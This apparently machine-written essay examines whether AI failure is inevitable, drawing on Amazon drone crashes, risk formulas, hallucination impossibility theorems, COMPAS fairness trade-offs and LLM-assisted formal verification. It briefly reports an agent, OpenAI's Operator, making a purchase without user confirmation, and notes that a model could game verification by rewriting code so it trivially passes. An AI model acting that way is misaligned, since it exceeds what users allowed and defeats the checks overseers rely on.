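# Whether Failure Is Inevitable in AI Systems, and How Failures Are Contained and Measured in Deployment

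## What counts as an AI failure, and how three research communities respond to it

An AI system fails when the whole system, including its model, software, sensors, tools and human operators, does not behave as people require. Some researchers try to prevent failure through proofs, better training or more careful engineering. Others expect it and try to limit the harm with fallbacks, permission limits, human checks and ways of undoing bad decisions. In ordinary speech, "failure" can mean a bug, a crash or an injury, but one can occur without the others, as happened in an accident in Oregon.

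### One crash, taken apart

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone, which takes off, flies and lands without a pilot, at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back towards its landing pad and cut the power to all six propellers while 217 feet up. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, attributed this to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Its record of the accident, which RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces, lists substantial damage to the aircraft and no injuries.

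The defect in the update was the *fault*, the condition that can cause a failure. The *failure* was the shutdown in mid-air. It wrecked the drone, but its *severity*, the amount of harm a failure does, was low, presumably because the drone fell on a test range. An MK30 weighs about 83 pounds, so the same fault and failure over a back garden could have killed someone.

How the fault worked is still partly in dispute. Claims Journal, citing Bloomberg, says the update made the drone's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) more prone to error in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

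A fault may not cause a failure immediately. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that fault-tolerant design can hide faults for some time. A failure can also occur without one obviously broken part. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant whose retrieval software fetches a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though each component seems to have done its job.

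Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable processes as failures, even when the result is right. Examples include an unauthorised action and a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning. This wide definition will raise the failure count of any system judged by it. Under a narrower one, though, an *agent* (an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machinery) would pass even if it broke the rules to finish its task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a similar case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

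### Terms for failing less and failing safely

*Robustness* is how unlikely a system is to fail, and *resilience* is how safely it fails and how well it recovers. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which, according to FLYING, the drone switches to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear spot. A year later, an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan, in much the same way. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reported that this drone lost a propeller, came down on a neighbour's garage and ended up tangled in power lines. Neither drone was robust against cables, and only the one in Waco was resilient.

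The Waco landing was a *fallback*, the simpler or safer behaviour a system switches to when normal operation is in doubt. Fallbacks are one kind of *containment*, which takes in any measure that limits the harm of a failure once it has begun. (Usage varies. Rabanser and colleagues use "robustness" for how well an agent keeps up its accuracy when a tool times out or someone rewords the instructions, so their robustness scores are not failure probabilities.)

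Every claim about reliability has an *operating envelope*, the conditions under which it is meant to hold. At 06:58 on 1 October 2025, in Tolleson, Arizona, Amazon's ground crew scanned the rooftops around its drone base and correctly found the route clear. Between 07:30 and 08:00, a construction crew changed those conditions by putting up a mobile crane a little over a mile away. At 09:49 a drone flew into the crane's boom, and a second drone hit it while the operator was still investigating the first collision, according to the NTSB narrative on NTSB Reports (2025).

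*Exposure* is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, and it is the denominator of any failure rate. Amazon says its drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that pace, one crash a month is one in about 180,000 flights, while at 60 flights a day it would be one in 1,800. Gil lists several accidents since October 2025, but Amazon was expanding the service during that time, so dividing the number of accidents by today's traffic would understate the accident rate. Pan and colleagues complain that records of AI failures rarely include exposure.

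*Abstention* means declining to answer or act, often by passing the case to a person. For example, a maintenance assistant abstains when it cannot confirm that a procedure is current and refers the question to an engineer. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour, which seems right. But a system that always abstained would be useless despite having no recorded failures, so failure rates should be reported with abstention rates.

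*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success. Of all the answers a system gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Good calibration alone is not enough to identify which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't use those reports to distinguish the failures from the successes.

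### How often, times how badly

Rabanser and colleagues combine frequency and severity in a formula that safety engineers have long used:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A violation here means that the agent broke a rule set for it, such as a ban on destructive operations. The second factor is the average severity across the tasks where a violation happened.

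Suppose a customer-service agent pays out a wrong refund in one task out of ten and loses $2 each time. Its risk is 0.1 × $2, or 20 cents per task. A second agent errs once in a thousand tasks but loses $5,000 each time, so its risk is 0.001 × $5,000, or $5 per task. The second agent's risk is 25 times higher even though it fails a hundredth as often.

But that ranking depends on the severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues score a violation 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. If the $2 slip is rated low and the $5,000 loss high, the ranking reverses, because the clumsy agent scores 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and its rival 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different judgements of how much worse a bad failure is than a mild one, which cannot be derived from the formula.

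An average also hides its own extremes. An agent that lost exactly $5 on every task would have the same expected loss as the rival above, and a company could simply budget for it. The rival looks flawless for long stretches and then loses $5,000. Rabanser and colleagues call safety violations a "tail phenomenon", a matter of rare extremes, and for that reason they keep safety out of their overall reliability score: an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% could otherwise come out looking fine. (Their separate safety score is still a product of two averages, so some of the problem remains inside it.)

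A wider spread of outcomes can make harm more likely even when the average stays the same. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives an illustration in which outcomes average 0.85 and anything below 0.8 counts as harmful. Widening the spread around that average raises the chance of a harmful outcome by more than 60%.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which Rabanser and colleagues cite for their formula, defines risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A rare disaster has its own entry in this list, but multiplying each scenario's likelihood by its consequences and adding the results hides it in a single total.

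The probability of harm also depends on whether it is measured over one interaction or many. One social media post may have a tiny chance of harming a reader, while a year of posts has a large one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) uses this example to show that the same product can rate as low-risk per interaction and high-risk over a population.

For judging containment, a finer split helps. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, breaks risk into three factors, which in simplified form are:

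$$P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{harm}]$$

Robustness reduces the first factor, while containment acts on the other two. Each needs its own evidence, and a long run without failures gives engineers almost no evidence of how their safeguards would perform during a failure. To learn that, they have to provoke failures, as Amazon does when it simulates obstructed landing zones and fog for its contingent landings.

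### Three communities and one drone

Research communities have given some of these factors more attention than others. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares three communities on the same question: "Is failure inevitable, how is it contained, and how is it measured?"

According to Dean and colleagues, AI safety formed around the worry that AI systems might become able to endanger humanity, and it sought systems that are provably beneficial. An agent with the right values would act well even in situations its designers had never considered. Failure therefore chiefly means a mismatch between the objective people intended and the one the system optimises. The standard example is an agent told to make paperclips that destroys humanity in the process. Because the stakes are so high, they write, the only recourse after a failure is the off-switch.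 The community gives resilience little separate attention because it relies on the agent to adapt after deployment.

Fair machine learning studies how data-driven decisions treat people and groups unequally. ProPublica's investigation of racial inequalities in the algorithms courts used for pretrial detention motivated much of the field's early work. Researchers in this field assume some failure will occur, because people disagree about what fairness is and some of its formal criteria conflict, so no system can meet them all. They respond by calling for *contestability*, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it corrected. Where the harm is too serious to rely on complaints and corrections, as some researchers believe of facial recognition, they reject the application altogether.

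Researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy, the branch of robotics and control engineering that deals with machines working around people, want systems to fail rarely and fail safely. They inherited this standard from aerospace, where engineers divide a system into subsystems so that the whole fails only if several parts fail at once. If two independent sensors each fail once in a thousand flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million.

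That calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so it does not hold for a *common-cause failure*, in which several fail together for the same reason. Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a lidar sensor and two metal "squat switches" that pressed in on touchdown. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the drone confirmed a landing if two of the three agreed. If so, a false lidar reading alone could not have confirmed a landing. The MK30 has no squat switches. Three people familiar with the programme told Bloomberg that a backup of this kind might have prevented the Pendleton crashes. Amazon called such statements irresponsible and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

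Dean and colleagues treat measurement less evenly, giving a definite quantity only for human-in-the-loop autonomy. That quantity is the probability of instability that a certifier will accept. For the other two communities, readers have to infer the measures from the paper's account of how each reaches agreement. AI safety relies on expert forecasts, while fair machine learning relies on debate that includes the people affected and on comparisons of error rates between groups.

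The paper then compares the three communities using the example of consumer drones. Human-in-the-loop engineers would define the system as the drone and its surroundings, including people, work out every state the drone could reach, and steer it away from those involving a collision. AI safety researchers would look beyond a single flight to fleets that plan in terms of goals and misinterpret what people want. They would try to resolve the risks through forecasting before anyone deploys the fleet, with autonomous weapons as the extreme case. Researchers in fair machine learning would ask whom the cameras identify and whether biased data makes identification less accurate for some groups. They might repair the data or reject drone surveillance outright.

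Amazon's record fits this division fairly well. The collisions and shutdowns are problems for control engineers. In College Station, Texas, however, residents objected to drones that were working as designed. They called the noise incessant and the flights an invasion of their space, and the mayor urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reject an expansion. Amazon stopped flying there in August 2025. A collision analysis would have found nothing wrong, but contestability is meant to address this kind of grievance. The record neither supports nor weakens AI safety's worry about misread intentions, since the trouble so far has come from cables, cranes and altitude readings.

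The scheme is an interpretation of these communities as they stood in 2021. Dean and colleagues say that the fields are young and their tastes "not set in stone", and their companion paper, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), describes the three areas as overlapping and "problematically defined". The portrait of AI safety is probably the most simplified. Dean and colleagues report a debate within that community about corrigibility, meaning people's ability to correct what a system has learned after they have built it. Researchers would have had little reason to debate this if they expected a perfect design.

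### Three things "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls AI failure inevitable may mean only that *some error is certain*. For a system in heavy use, this follows almost from arithmetic alone. If each use has a probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. If drones crashed on one flight in a million, 6,000 flights a day would give about an 89% chance of at least one crash within a year.

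The claim that *a given failure is certain* is much stronger. The Pendleton shutdowns came from one software update. Amazon changed the altitude sensing, and the FAA approved the changes in March 2025. The later accidents on Gil's list involve a crane, cables and an apartment building, and he describes none of them as a drone switching itself off in the air. Going by these reports, crashes continued after that particular failure stopped.

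*Catastrophe is certain* is a different claim again, because it requires that the failure happens, that nothing contains it, and that the harm is enormous. Even if failure is certain, the other two may not be. Even a probability of catastrophe can be hard to interpret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an extinction probability is informative only with a clear time horizon, clear assumptions about deployment, stated evidence and a defined endpoint. Two forecasters who give 5% and 50% may be assuming different decades or different safeguards.

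A possible catastrophe can deserve precautions even if it is unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this case using the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA of disaster without any large statistical trials to support them. The larger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking a warning seriously. Critics call such reasoning "Pascal's mugging" because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster could use it to forbid almost anything. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. This reply depends on those probabilities, and the paper grants that such figures are often imprecise and contested.

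## Proofs that some errors cannot be removed

Even a tiny failure rate makes some error nearly certain in a heavily used system. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove, without assuming a failure rate, that errors must occur. Most of their theorems concern a program that receives a question and returns an answer, and all depend on conditions that a real system may or may not meet.

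### Questions that no program can always answer

In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no computer program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question in certain domains. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop or run for ever.

Suppose a system F always outputs yes or no when asked whether a program will stop. A programmer can then write a program D that contains a copy of F, runs it on the question "Will D stop?" and does the opposite. If F outputs yes, D runs forever, and if F outputs no, D stops. Either way, F is wrong about D. The programmer could patch F with the right answer for D, but the patched system is a new program, and someone can build a new D that it gets wrong.

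The argument requires that F is computable (an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could do what it does), that F must answer every question, and that the domain includes questions about programs. It applies to both neural networks and hand-written rules. It doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, because an algorithm can decide every statement in it. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, adds that we can't infer from the existence of such an algorithm whether a deployed language model will answer correctly.

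A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid all wrong answers by never answering. Imamura therefore asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. He calls a system *sound* if none of its definite answers is wrong, and says that it *covers* a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to each. Using classical results, he shows that for some sets of questions, no computable system can be sound and also cover the set.

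A textbook construction shows why. Suppose F must answer yes for every program that prints 1 and no for every program that prints 0, but may abstain on the rest, which run forever without printing anything. Let D be a program that runs F on D itself, prints 0 if F answers yes, and prints 1 if F answers no or abstains. Either answer from F is then wrong. If F abstains, it makes no error, but D prints 1, so F has missed a question it had to answer. Filling such gaps by hand would never finish, because a sound system with only finitely many gaps could be patched into a sound system with none, which the argument rules out.

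Imamura applies this to mathematics. In any consistent formal theory strong enough for Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable system can say yes to every provable statement, no to every refutable one, and always return some response. A program that searched through all possible proofs would settle every provable or refutable statement, but it would run forever on a statement that is neither. A system that is never wrong must therefore fail to settle some provable or refutable statements, or sometimes never respond. Imamura says that his theorem does not estimate how often users would encounter either problem.

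### Errors on infinitely many questions

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a *hallucination*. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which a model hallucinates if it fails to give the correct answer to at least one possible question. The paper adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument.

A table can list every model, at every stage of its training, in its rows and every possible question in its columns, with each cell holding that model's answer to that question. Xu and colleagues define a "true" answer to the first question that differs from the first model's answer, a true answer to the second question that differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal, so every model is wrong at least once. If the true answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed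 up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof covers any collection of models that a program could list, which includes all current ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible".

But the proof defines truth as an artificial function built to contradict the models, with no connection to medicine, law or anything else people ask about. Xu and colleagues do list some natural tasks that are too hard for current models to compute in general, such as writing out every string of a given length, where the number of strings grows exponentially. They acknowledge that their theorem does not explain errors on problems that a model is able to compute. Those errors include most everyday hallucinations, since recalling a date, for example, takes very little computation.

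Xu and colleagues allow two ways out. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. (A calculator alone would not be enough. A model with a calculator is still a program, so it can have its own row in the table.)

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the diagonal argument but denies that it explains practical errors. An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose question 0 comes up half the time, question 1 a quarter, question 2 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from 20 onwards is wrong on infinitely many, but users will see an error less than once in a million questions.

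Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of hallucination can be brought arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a "rote memorizer", which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. This works because long questions are rare and enough data will contain nearly all the short ones. But the amount of data required is enormous, since a 27-character alphabet allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. They also show that no algorithm can do much better without assumptions about language or the world.

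Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a reliable model soon, but it does show that the diagonal argument alone does not prove that errors must be frequent. The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) takes the opposing view that errors are inevitable in an open world, where past data cannot guarantee future correctness.

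### A minimum error rate for base models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for *base models*, which are models trained only to imitate a large body of text, before any further training to make them helpful or truthful. The proof assumes that the text contains no errors, so the model cannot have copied its mistakes.

The proof links writing to sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half picked at random from all plausible errors. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. The base model sorts the pile by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

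$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

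The bound comes from counting the sorting mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a share *x* of the errors. Each has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share *x* of the model's output. If the model also rejects valid statements that make up a share *y* of the training text, at least *y* − δ of its output falls below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are only |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors. The total error rate is therefore at least *x* + *y* − |V|/|E| − δ, where *x* + *y* is twice the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly.

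Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their reasoning uses an estimator due to Turing, in which the share of observations that have occurred only once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. A base model cannot know a birthday that was missing from its training data.

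The 20% figure is rounded. The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts 2/364, the miscalibration δ and a term that shrinks as the training data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million.

Better models can remove other kinds of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before answering, counts letters reliably. Working step by step in this way cannot supply a fact such as a stranger's birthday.

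The bound is only useful if δ is small. Standard pretraining pushes it towards zero, because a miscalibrated model could improve its training score by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was noticeably less calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. A system can also avoid hallucination by design. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

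They therefore state that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", and contrast this with the claim of Xu and colleagues. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions are unanswerable.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues discuss general problem solvers that must eventually answer questions outside their training data, and a database with a calculator is not one. A system that never hallucinates is easy to build if it can be nearly useless, but neither paper solves the harder problem of how much such a system can answer about ordinary facts.

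### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist through later training partly because of how developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores higher on average than abstaining.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

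$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, the same answer has an expected score of −1, and the model should abstain.

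The rule makes abstention worthwhile, but a model that is equally confident about everything will still answer either every question or none.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried something similar on existing models without retraining. In the prompt, they told the model it would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence score and included some principles about honesty and evidence. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered about 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

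That is a real improvement, but a well-calibrated model following those payoffs would have kept its error rate below 30%. The model also withheld about 19% of the answers it would have got right. Keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence gave this model a slightly lower error rate, 32%, at the same coverage.

### Saying anything new

The error bound leaves open whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) show that this does not help in an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 and which does not include prompts. Das and Srivastava prove that a model almost certainly hallucinates if it *innovates*, meaning that it gives any probability to statements outside its training data.

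Their argument assumes that the world contains at most *K* facts, that |U| statements do not appear in the training data, and that each of these statements is equally likely to be a fact. The chance that any given new statement is true is then at most *K*/|U|. With 1,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, that is at most one in a million. Das and Srivastava also bound the share of the model's new statements that are false. With these numbers, there is at least a 99% chance that the share is 99.99% or more.

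Kalai and Vempala's 2024 bound weakens as the training data grows unless they add a further assumption, so it left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the amount of data, even without that assumption. More data alone therefore does not solve the problem for a model that keeps innovating at the same rate.

These figures come almost entirely from the assumption that unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for addition, because a model that has learned the rule can give correct sums it never saw in training. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala themselves distinguish "arbitrary" facts, which a model has to observe, from "systematic" facts, which follow from rules.

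The framework also defines truth oddly. If the training text comes from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every way

A different kind of impossibility concerns how errors are distributed among groups. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a tool that courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely to have a medium or high score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

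Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that these two ideas of fairness generally conflict. Chouldechova's version needs only four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
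- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Correctly flagged people make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − *p*)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. So (1 − *p*)FPR equals *p*(1 − FNR) times (1 − PPV)/PPV, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives

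$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If a tool for predicting reoffending has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. For example, suppose each group has 1,000 people, the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3. In the group with a 50% base rate, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. It also flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the group with a 30% base rate, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of about 13%.

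The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, in which case PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for numerical scores. They require scores to be calibrated within each group, with the same average score for reoffenders in both groups and the same average for non-reoffenders. This is possible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

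ProPublica's data for Broward County, counting medium and high scores as flags, give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (two years) | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |

Northpointe could point to the second row, where the groups are close, and ProPublica to the last two rows, where they are far apart. The formula also gives a sense of how much of the gap in false positive rates was unavoidable. If the tool had been tuned to give white defendants the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, and the gap would have shrunk only from 22 percentage points to 18.

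Both sides' arithmetic was correct. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care most about the false positive rate, while a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone. The theorem does not determine which matters more. It also takes the base rates as given, but ProPublica measured reoffending by new criminal charges. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates is due to policing. Replacing COMPAS with a human judge would not remove the conflict, because the formula applies to anyone who sorts people into two categories.

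### From theorems to systems in use

The fairness formula gives actual error rates because its users put measured rates into it. Using the theorems about language models to estimate a product's error rate takes much more information, such as how often users ask each kind of question. If a base model gets 20% of obscure birthdays wrong, but only one question in a thousand asks for one, those errors affect one question in 5,000. In a genealogy service, the same model could be wrong on nearly one question in five.

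None of these theorems measures severity either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors by magnitude, so a wrong birthday counts the same as a wrong drug dose. A false positive from COMPAS causes harm only through how a court uses it. The theorems support the claim that some error is certain under their conditions, but not that catastrophe is certain.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless claim that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails or human control, and they call this a "direct corollary" of their theorem. The claim does not follow from the proof, though it may be sensible advice. The diagonal argument applies to every computer program, including an aircraft's autopilot, yet engineers trust an autopilot because it rarely fails at its narrow task.

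## Proofs that particular failures can be ruled out or bounded

No program can determine for every other program whether it will stop, but people can prove that a particular program always stops, or that it never reads memory outside its own data. Such proofs can rule out a specific failure before anyone uses the system. When engineers can't rule out a failure, they can sometimes prove an upper limit on how often it will happen. Both kinds of proof rest on assumptions, and most known failures of verified systems come from assumptions that were wrong.

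### From specification to machine-checked proof

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers write the requirement as a *specification* in formal logic. They also need a *model* of how the system and its surroundings behave, such as what each instruction does on a given processor. The proof shows that the system always meets the specification if the model is accurate. A program called a proof checker confirms every step.

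A specification can be too weak to be useful. Suppose a programmer verifies a sorting program against the requirement that its output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). It took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-QED*). Few projects could commit that much labor. Language models can now write the proofs instead, and their tendency to make things up matters much less here than elsewhere, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

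### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the startup Theorem applied this approach to 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI that can easily find and exploit bugs.

The project started from *fuzz harnesses*, short test programs that developers already use to feed random data into a library and see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues describe a pipeline that compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. The pipeline then generates a theorem stating that this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof checker Rocq checks it.

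Claude proved a theorem for each of 239 test programs, called harnesses, covering every input smaller than 64 MB. On any such input, the harness finishes normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions, whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it arranges memory. Where Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version, so the guarantee does not cover unpatched copies. Claude found hundreds of these bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. A model could cheat by rewriting a program so that it trivially cannot crash. To discourage this, the developers penalised patches and audited all of them.

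The theorems cover only single-threaded programs, and only the calls that each harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate the second limit with a constructed example, a library with a function that reads the next few bytes of a stream. The function should check each request against the number of bytes that remain, but it mistakenly checks against the stream's total length. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the theorem about it is true despite the bug.

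They propose harnesses that can turn input into any legal sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges, because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences are harder. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that someone has proved. That seems sensible now that proofs take little effort, because people have less reason to choose a worthwhile theorem than they did when a proof took twenty person-years.

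### Bugs in verified software

The assumptions behind these proofs can fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and found 16. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. One server crashed when a system call delivered only part of a client's request, because its code relied on a single call always delivering the whole request. Two of the bugs in the tools could make them accept incorrect programs.

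A study of three research prototypes found no bugs in their verified protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with each other, despite a targeted search. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The sample is small, but the pattern is encouraging. The components that did have bugs were typically only a few hundred lines of code, so engineers know where to concentrate their tests.

A more recent test had a similar result. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent attacked the library with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in the runtime of Lean, the language used for both the program and the proofs. Every Lean proof assumes that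 this runtime is correct. The agent also found that a 156-byte ZIP file with a stated content size of several exabytes could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified.

Models of the environment can be slightly wrong too. The Anthropic project also produced a Python interpreter, with a proof that it follows a formal model of CPython, the standard implementation. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the interpreter matched the real CPython on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

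Specifications are harder to check, because there may be nothing to compare them with except what people intended. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 verified software projects, AI models found 38 defective specifications across nine projects by proving them wrong. Some were false of the software they described, and others were impossible for any program to satisfy. This method can't catch a specification that is true but too weak, like the one for the sorting program. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), whose reviewers found defects even in published standards, concludes that a specification's adequacy "cannot be proved".

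### Quantitative guarantees for AI

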